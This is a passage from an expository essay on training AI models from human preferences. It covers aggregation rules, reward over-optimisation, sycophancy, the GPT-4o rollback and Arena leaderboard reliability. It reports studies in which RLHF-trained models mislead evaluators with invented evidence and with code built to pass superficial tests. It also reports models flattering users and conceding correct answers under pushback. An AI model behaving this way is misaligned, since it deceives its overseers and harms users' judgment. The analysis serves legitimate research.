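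Adding more annotators doesn't solve this. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, compare a learner with one that has access to an ideal judge. Leaving out constants, the total shortfall over $K$ rounds with $M$ sources of feedback is

$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

where $\omega$ limits how far any source's choices systematically depart from the ideal judge's. Over 10,000 rounds, going from one source to 100 cuts the first term from 100 to 10 and leaves $\omega$ unchanged. Treating all the labels as unbiased can be much worse, with a shortfall that grows like $\omega\sqrt{K}$. The result also assumes that there is one ideal judge, which is what people with different values dispute.

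The simplest way to weight annotators is to remove some of them. When Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If a developer used these verdicts to teach a model what to refuse, removing the less consistent annotators would change the labels on those prompts.

The consistent half was also stricter, so the new labels aren't necessarily better, and the study didn't test whether they improve a trained model. Using only the *less* consistent half also changed the verdicts on 11 prompts, compared with 17 for the consistent half, according to an appendix.

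#### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version it outputs an average $m$ and a spread $s$, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. An answer that some people love and others hate gets a wide spread. The spread doesn't shrink to zero with more data, because it represents differences between people or situations rather than a shortage of examples.

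The method detected the mixture of questions in HH-RLHF without being given any information about it. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could use such a drop as a warning and read the answers with the widest spreads of scores.

Developers can also train cautiously by using a score near the bottom of an answer's range instead of its average. When one version of the method used the average, it scored the harmful answer to a jailbreak higher in 32% of cases, compared with 25% for the ordinary reward model. Using the low score reduced this to 13%. The cautious version was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model at predicting which harmless answers people found more helpful (66% compared with 68%).

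In the 60–40 split, a cautious developer would choose B, because nobody ranks it last. Caution works well when low scores are warnings about harm, but it favours bland answers when they come from people who dislike a joke or a political view. It also doesn't resolve the cycle, where all three answers have the same average and spread.

#### Training without a single score

Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores and works directly with the probability that people prefer one answer to another. It treats training as a game between two models, each trying to give the answer people prefer, and looks for the model $\pi$ that does best against its toughest opponent $\pi'$:

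$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The solution wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. In the three-way cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. A model that always gives A would lose to one that always gives C, but no opponent can beat an even mixture on average.

Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from single comparisons. The guarantee holds regardless of which pairs people compare and how close the model has to stay to its reference model. This result is the strongest theoretical argument for replacing the reward model when users have different preferences.

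Nash learning also follows the majority. In the 60–40 split it always gives A, which 40% of people rank last, while ordinary RLHF would choose the compromise. Users may dislike getting randomly varying answers to the same question. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can. Developers can't solve the game exactly for open-ended text, so they approximate the solution by training the model against versions of itself.

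#### Different models for different people

If the two groups in the 60–40 split used separate models, everyone could have their first choice. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that averaging different users' preferences produces inaccurate rewards and serves subgroups poorly. Their reward model infers a hidden variable for each user and scores answers accordingly. Treating the groups separately also removes the cycle, because each group's preferences are consistent.

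Personalisation needs more than one anonymous comparison per person, because an even split between A and B could come from indifferent people or from two groups with strong preferences. Asking everyone twice would distinguish the two cases, since about half of the indifferent people would change their choice. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the types of people in a population. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for collecting preferences among three answers instead of two, called ternary preferences, because standard methods with binary comparisons miss hidden groups.

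Collecting several judgements from each person costs more and requires developers to record who made each one. Personalisation also works only if a user's choices reflect a stable preference, and people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices only 68% of the time. Some decisions can't vary by user because they affect other people, such as whether a model should explain how to disable a reactor's safety system.

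#### Choosing a voting rule openly

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for combining them, whether or not the developer chose it. Developers could choose the rule deliberately. It decides the outcome in the 60–40 split, where ranking by average wins favours B and ranking by majority contests favours A.

Other rules put more weight on fairness. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everybody a satisfaction of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but multiplying the satisfaction of one person from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so a rule based on the product favours the answer that treats people alike. A developer can't apply such a rule with only one comparison per person, because the choices don't show how strongly anyone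 feels.

A language model can produce endless versions of the same answer, whereas an election has a fixed list of candidates. One fix is to give each answer less weight the more similar answers there are, so that paraphrases of A no longer add to its support. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this keeps the scores stable when near-duplicates are added to the dataset. The developer still has to define "similar", and a measure that treats a polite refusal and a blunt one as the same answer would hide a difference that annotators may care about.

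## What happens when a model is trained to win approval?

Voting rules and noise-tolerant training help when annotators disagree or slip at random, but not when most annotators make the same mistake. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Collecting 10,000 comparisons instead of 100 narrows the margin of error on that figure from about ten percentage points to about one, but the reward model still learns to score the wrong answer higher. Majority voting makes the wrong answer win more often. If each annotator independently picks it 60% of the time, a panel of five picks it 68% of the time and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time.

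Training on approval can therefore fail in two ways. The reward model may mispredict what annotators would choose, or correctly predict a choice that is a mistake. More comparisons reduce mispredictions, but they also make the reward model better at reproducing mistakes that annotators share.

### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimised to score higher and higher on a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this large model. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

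They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-$n$, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With both methods, the small reward model's score kept rising while the true score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the true score $R$ well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

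Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the measure of drift that developers penalise in RLHF. The constant $a$ reflects how fast quality improves early on, and $b$ reflects how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the reward model. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.2, the best-of-$n$ score would peak at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At $d = 5$ the gain would be back to zero.

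Lambert explains in the RLHF Book that an over-optimised model earns higher scores from the reward model, even on new prompts, but the scores no longer track what users want. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak true score. The drift penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the true score the model could reach at a given amount of drift, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

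Those experiments used GPT-3-era models, but later work has found a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model, follow nearly the same curve when GPT-4 judges the answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

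Collecting fresh comparisons of the improved model's answers helps reduce over-optimisation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the whole procedure four times with a small language model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, especially when they kept the data from all earlier rounds, but some remained after the fourth. For most versions of the method, the gains diminished after three rounds.

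Adding more data of the same kind helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest true score each one could produce grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling the gain would require raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. A formula with $\log M$ fit almost as well in some tests, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

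In the experiments by Gao, Wolf, Aouad and their colleagues, a larger reward model supplied the labels instead of people, and its labels were correct by definition. The results therefore show how a reward model's errors in predicting those labels limit training, but not what happens when people supply wrong labels.

### What annotators reward by mistake

The most familiar bias is towards longer answers, as in OpenAI's work on summaries. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length in DPO-style training doesn't fix over-optimisation and may make it worse.

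A confident tone also makes people miss errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of 900 texts while another group marked specific faults. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because checking facts takes more effort than noticing a refusal.

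The researchers then told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors in the authoritative answers. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. This may partly reflect that good answers sound assured, but that doesn't explain why the crowd workers misjudged the facts.

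Annotators may also reward sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then predicted from those features which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

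AI assistants of the time were easy to sway. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. But training against Anthropic's reward model increased only some kinds of sycophancy, and some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can be only part of the cause.

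In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. For three sets of human choices, they had an AI model grade how agreeable the answers were and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's grades matched the majority judgment of three researchers on 92% of a test sample.

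| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public voting site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. People in Community Alignment favored the less agreeable answer by two points. Some datasets do reward agreement where a correction is needed, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that people generally prefer flattery.

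### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

A weak bias in the data can still have a large effect on a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases it. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. Under the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, that share changes by

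$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that agree, $m_0$ is the average over those that don't, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. As before, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ the strength of the drift penalty. Sycophancy rises whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose 62% of annotators prefer agreement, which means a score gap of 0.5 under the Bradley–Terry formula, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. Training raises the agreement rate to 40% with $\beta$ at 0.5 and to 97% with $\beta$ at 0.1. Developers rarely train all the way to the ideal solution, so real changes are smaller but go in the same direction.

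The formula also shows two ways in which the average score can be misleading. A model that almost never agrees with false beliefs has a $p$ near zero, so even a biased reward model barely changes it. A few flattering answers with extremely high scores can also push $m_1$ above $m_0$ even if corrections score better on average. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

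Researchers still disagree about how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that findings are mixed partly because of how studies measure sycophancy. Studies often count how many answers a model changes after a user objects. That number depends on how much the objection sways the model and how firmly the model initially held its answer, and post-training changes the second far more than the first.

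### Answers that convince people without being right

Flattery is fairly easy to spot once someone looks for it. More seriously, training on approval may teach a model to hide its errors from the people who check its work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

One task was to answer a question about a long passage by picking one of two options and arguing for it. The other was to write a program. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with RLHF and hired 35 experienced readers and ten programming students to judge output from before and after the training. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced what.

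| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Share of wrong verdicts | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model built on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions; reward model built on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs; reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

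Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more accurate. In the second case, the readers did worse than chance. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs than on the earlier ones, so neither group was trying less hard.

The models had learned different tricks for each task. When answering questions, they backed wrong answers with invented statistics and quotations, and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. When programming, they wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests a person was likely to try. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58%, and its neater layout made the mistake easy to find.

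For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning alone.

The experiment has limits. The models were small, and the programming reward was designed to imitate how people check programs rather than trained on their verdicts. The evaluators also worked under time pressure, though so do most annotators. The results show that ordinary RLHF can produce this effect, but they don't measure how large it is in today's products.

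Sharma and colleagues found that well-written falsehoods can also persuade people who have no reason to want flattery. For each of 266 misconceptions, they had a language model write a correction with an explanation, along with thousands of answers endorsing the misconception. A reward model then picked the most appealing endorsement. Crowd workers who didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest ones, the reward model for Claude 2 preferred the falsehood 45% of the time.

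### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind followed an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

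OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past chats and recent data. Each had looked like an improvement when tested alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

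The update then passed most of OpenAI's checks. It did well on the company's standard test sets, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it, but the test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. These reflect much the same kind of approval as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on both.

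The only warning came from expert testers who talked to the model before launch. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what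 went wrong* (2025) dates the statement to 29 April.

OpenAI also said it would treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and would add tests for sycophancy. It published no data showing how much of the change came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and said only that they "likely" amplified it. Its failure to catch the problem is better documented. Users' approval influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it, and outweighed the judgment of the few people who were assessing the model against the company's written standard.

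### What sycophantic models do to users

GPT-4o was an extreme case, but milder sycophancy was common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster wasn't at fault in 51% of cases.

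In a further experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a version that tended to take their side. These participants rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An experiment with written scenarios and 804 other people gave similar results.

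The experiments measured what people said just after the conversation, so they don't show whether anyone failed to apologise as a result. Approval is still a poor guide here, because a developer who compared the two chatbots by ratings or return visits would have kept the one that made people less willing to make up.

Adapting a model to its user gives it more information about what that user would like to hear, and can make undue agreement more common. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages designed to invite such agreement. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. A previous conversation that revealed a person's personality also raised the rate, even when that person was not the user, whereas a long analytical text slightly lowered it.

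### Why a click may not show what a person wants

Cheng's participants knew what they were rating. But clicks, return visits and time spent are even weaker evidence, because people often do things they wouldn't choose on reflection. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user as having two parts. A deliberate part decides whether to start using something, and an impulsive part decides how long to continue. The system measures only the behaviour and optimises for more of it. One of the paper's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress.

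Suppose such a chatbot keeps a user talking for 30 minutes when it is affirming and 10 minutes when it is challenging, and the challenging sessions do the user more good. If the user accepts every session, the chatbot's best strategy is always to affirm. The user can change that only by refusing affirming sessions more than two-thirds of the time, so that offering one yields less than 10 minutes on average. Each refusal means giving up some value now, because even an affirming session has some, for a benefit that comes only later.

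Shirali proves that users in this situation who look ahead beyond a critical horizon can steer the system towards what they want, while the system steers the rest. The horizon can be long, and other users with different interests affect it. But it becomes much shorter if users can send a small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click that means "I don't want this". Shirali assumes that the system already knows how different types of users behave, and didn't test the model on real users. Still, the model explains how a company could collect accurate data on what millions of people do and train a product they would rather not have.

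Asking users to rate an answer later might serve the same purpose as the extra click. Someone who enjoyed hearing that a quarrel was all their sister's fault might rate that answer differently a week later. OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction reflects a similar idea, but long-term feedback arrives slowly and is harder to trace to a particular answer.

### Can better judging solve the problem?

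Defenders of human feedback can reply that most of this evidence comes from hurried crowd workers and casual users, and that a developer could choose better raters and ask them better questions. Some evidence supports this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment rewards agreement less because of who the raters were and how they were asked. But the three datasets also contain different conversations, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

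Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, several worked examples and a trained group of annotators would reduce how much a good or bad first impression affects judgements of accuracy. When they checked the sampled answers more closely, they found errors that the crowdworkers had missed. OpenAI's expert testers likewise noticed something that its users' ratings didn't show.

Clearer instructions can help even after people's preferences have been collected. Sharma and colleagues gave the reward model for Claude 2 a short opening exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers. It then picked more truthful answers, but still fell well short of an ideal judge. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief, and they derive the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Their method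 requires knowing which beliefs are false, which is difficult when annotators can't tell.

Giving labellers more time does not by itself keep a model from misleading people. In Wen and colleagues' study, one reward model learned from people who had been told to do their best with no time limit, and the model trained with it still misled the readers. The labellers may have been careful, but the reward model only approximated their judgments, and the readers who judged the result were in a hurry.

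AI-assisted critique addresses the shortage of time and expertise by reducing what the person must find alone. A second model lists possible errors in the output, and the person checks the list before deciding. For the tasks in Wen's study, such an assistant could check whether a quotation appears in the passage, or write 30 tests where a student wrote three. Related proposals also leave the decision to a person, but have a model break the task into smaller parts, or have two models argue opposite sides.

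Wen and colleagues recommend this line of work but didn't test it. They note that most studies of such aids hadn't measured whether they help with errors that are designed, or trained, to escape notice. This matters because an assistant that catches ordinary bugs may miss the ones that survive training. They did test an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than guessing on the models that RLHF had made misleading.

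## Can human judges still tell which AI model is better?

People can still tell leading AI models apart when they judge demanding work, such as a finished web page or a freelance project. In ordinary chat, their preferences now split almost evenly between the best models. Public voting sites collect millions of judgements, mostly on everyday prompts. Studies that hire professionals collect far fewer judgements but use harder tasks, and they can rank the same models differently.

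### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known public leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later called itself LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then shows the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

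Arena fits the ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. The ratings use a scale like that of chess. With a tie counting as half a win, a lead of $d$ points predicts that the higher-rated model wins this share of comparisons:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss, and a 100-point lead means a win rate of 64%.

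A rating based on few votes is uncertain, so Arena also gives each model a range of ranks. LMArena defines a model's best rank as the one it would have if its rating were at the top of its margin of error and every other model's rating were at the bottom of its own. The worst rank assumes the opposite. Arena used to show only the best rank, which favoured new models with few votes.

### Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2

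In the week of 16–22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking with 1527 points, while Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had 1503. A 24-point lead implies that people would prefer Carbon in about 53% of direct comparisons between the two. Distinguishing that from an even split would take about 800 votes.

ITHome's *AI Model Weekly Ranking* (2026, in Chinese) gave margins of error of 10 points for Carbon and 9 for Fable 5.2, so Carbon's lead was probably real. With those margins, Carbon could have ranked anywhere from first to third, and Fable 5.2 no higher than third.

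More surprisingly, Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model, also had 1503 points. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists its successor, Opus 4.7, as early as April. Fable 5.2 had 1502 points on the board dated 22 November (Arena, 2026). ITHome reported the same ratings for all three models a week later, so the near-tie persisted as more votes came in.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks them by their combined results on a set of benchmarks. In late October, Gemini 4 Carbon led its index by one point, according to Kuai Keji's *Google's Strongest Model Gemini 4 Carbon Officially Released* (2026, in Chinese), and Arena's voters also ranked Carbon first. But after Fable 5.2 came out in November, Artificial Analysis ranked it first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, while Arena's text ranking had no OpenAI model in its top 15.

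### Why the votes and the tests disagree

Everyday prompts may no longer be hard enough to separate strong models. If two models both write a good birthday message, voters choose by taste or at random, and the win rate stays near 50% even if one model is much better at harder tasks.

In 2025 Arena created a separate category for prompts that require expertise. These made up 5.5% of all prompts but separated the models more sharply, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). A model that won 90% of comparisons on such prompts and half of all the others would have an overall win rate of 52%, a lead of only about 15 rating points.

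Arena's ranking for web development supports this explanation. It also uses blind votes, but the voters compare web pages that the models have built.

| Model | Text chat | Web development |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 1769 ± 15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 1765 ± 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ± 6 | 1819 ± 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 1629 ± 8 (September) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 1824 ± 16 |

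Fable 5.2 and its predecessor Fable 5 were one point apart in chat but 195 points apart in web development, which predicts that voters would prefer Fable 5.2's page about 75% of the time. Fable 5's web rating comes from an earlier ranking that ITHome reported in September. Ratings can drift between months, but the drift was probably small, since Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max had 1670 points in both rankings. Some of the models also ran at different effort settings in the two columns. Even so, a gap this large is good evidence that people can see the improvement when the task reveals it.

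Easy prompts can explain why Fable 5.2 tied with Opus 4.6, but not why Google's models took the top three places. If voters chose at random between equally good answers, no model would lead. Voters seem to prefer how the Gemini models answer in chat, and that preference doesn't carry over to other work. *Gemini 4 Models Take the Top Three Places in Arena's Text Ranking* (Yang, 2026, in Chinese) reported that Gemini 4 Argon came second in text but eleventh in Arena's ranking of agents.

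A benchmark index can also miss qualities that users value, such as clear explanations or a suitable tone. Someone who wants advice on a difficult email gains little from a model's skill at advanced mathematics, so Arena's votes may be the better guide for them.

People who gave the models longer tasks did notice Fable 5.2's strengths. Arena's agent ranking draws on how users behave during real tasks, such as whether they praise the result, complain or have to correct the model. Fable 5.2 scored 69% on praise relative to complaints, and Opus 5.5, which came second overall, scored 41%. The gap was smaller for confirmed task success, at 23% to 19%.

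Price and speed complicate the comparison. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first by 107 points, but the median coding task cost $33.11 and took an hour with Fable, compared with $2.17 and 17 minutes with Carbon. Some users could therefore reasonably choose Carbon, even for programming.

### Separating style from substance

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to measure how much votes depend on presentation. They added four features to the Bradley–Terry fit: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The fit estimates how much each feature helps an answer win and adjusts the models' ratings for those effects.

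They divided the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. Length had a much larger effect than any of the formatting features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

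The adjustment can remove real differences in quality. Li and colleagues point out that an answer to a reasoning question may be both longer and better because it explains the steps. The fit can't show whether voters rewarded the explanation or the extra words, so the researchers suggested randomised trials to find out.

Arena has since corrected for two other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Voters in these comparisons tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to.

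None of these corrections deals with voters who don't check the facts. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer had made up a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Random voting would produce about 50% disagreement, so by Surge's standards the votes were no better than chance. But disagreement could also be this high if many of the votes were between answers of similar quality. Surge also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells expert annotation and runs a competing leaderboard, Antidote, for which doctors, lawyers and engineers grade the answers. Surge says these graders "read every word".

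### Testing many versions and publishing one

Developers can also raise their ratings by choosing which version of a model to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million Arena comparisons. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions under codenames and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

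Every rating is partly luck, so the highest of several ratings tends to be too high. To test this, the team submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The team also simulated the gain from choosing the best version. The paper gives this gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

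Arena disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*:

- **The size of the gain.** Arena said the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of quality between versions. By its own estimate, a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new votes come in.
- **The identical copies.** Their margins of error overlapped, so the different scores were ordinary statistical noise.
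- **Fair access.** Any developer could test as many versions as Arena had capacity for, under a policy it had published in March 2024.

Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck. But 11 points is a substantial gap on the current board, where 12 points separated third place from tenth in the week of 16–22 November. New votes also don't remove the advantage of picking the version that best suits Arena's voters. Arena sees this as helping developers find their best model, but it is also a form of best-of-$n$ selection, applied to whole models instead of single answers, and can lead to the same over-optimisation.

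The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first reply had skipped this point about cherry-picking. Arena later said that if a model's developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

Singh and colleagues also found that developers had unequal access to Arena's data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) shared about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 fixed prompts, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. Several of the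 researchers, including Singh, worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

### The Llama 4 episode

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena in early April 2025, but people who tried the released model didn't find it that good. A likely reason is that Meta had given Arena a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", as the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes. According to Surge, when that version was asked what time it was, it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question.

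Judging by Arena's later rankings, voters placed the version of Maverick made for conversation about 100 places above the released one. In a sample ranking from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the conversational version stood just below xAI's Grok 3 Preview and just above Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the board of 22 November 2026, those two models were 158th and 161st out of 427, and the released Maverick was 260th.

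### Two votes can change the winner

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how much Arena's ranking depends on individual votes. They estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. In one Arena dataset, removing two votes (0.003% of the total) changed which model came first.

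Huang and colleagues chose the two votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, and removing two at random would rarely change it. The result mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied, which is a good reason to ignore a one-point lead but not a 100-point one. Deliberate manipulation is a more serious concern, and they cite a study in which a few hundred fake votes could change the top of the ranking.

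Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test, were much less sensitive. Huang and colleagues think this is likely because it used expert judges and carefully written prompts. Replacing people with AI judges didn't make rankings consistently more or less stable.

### Professionals judging real work

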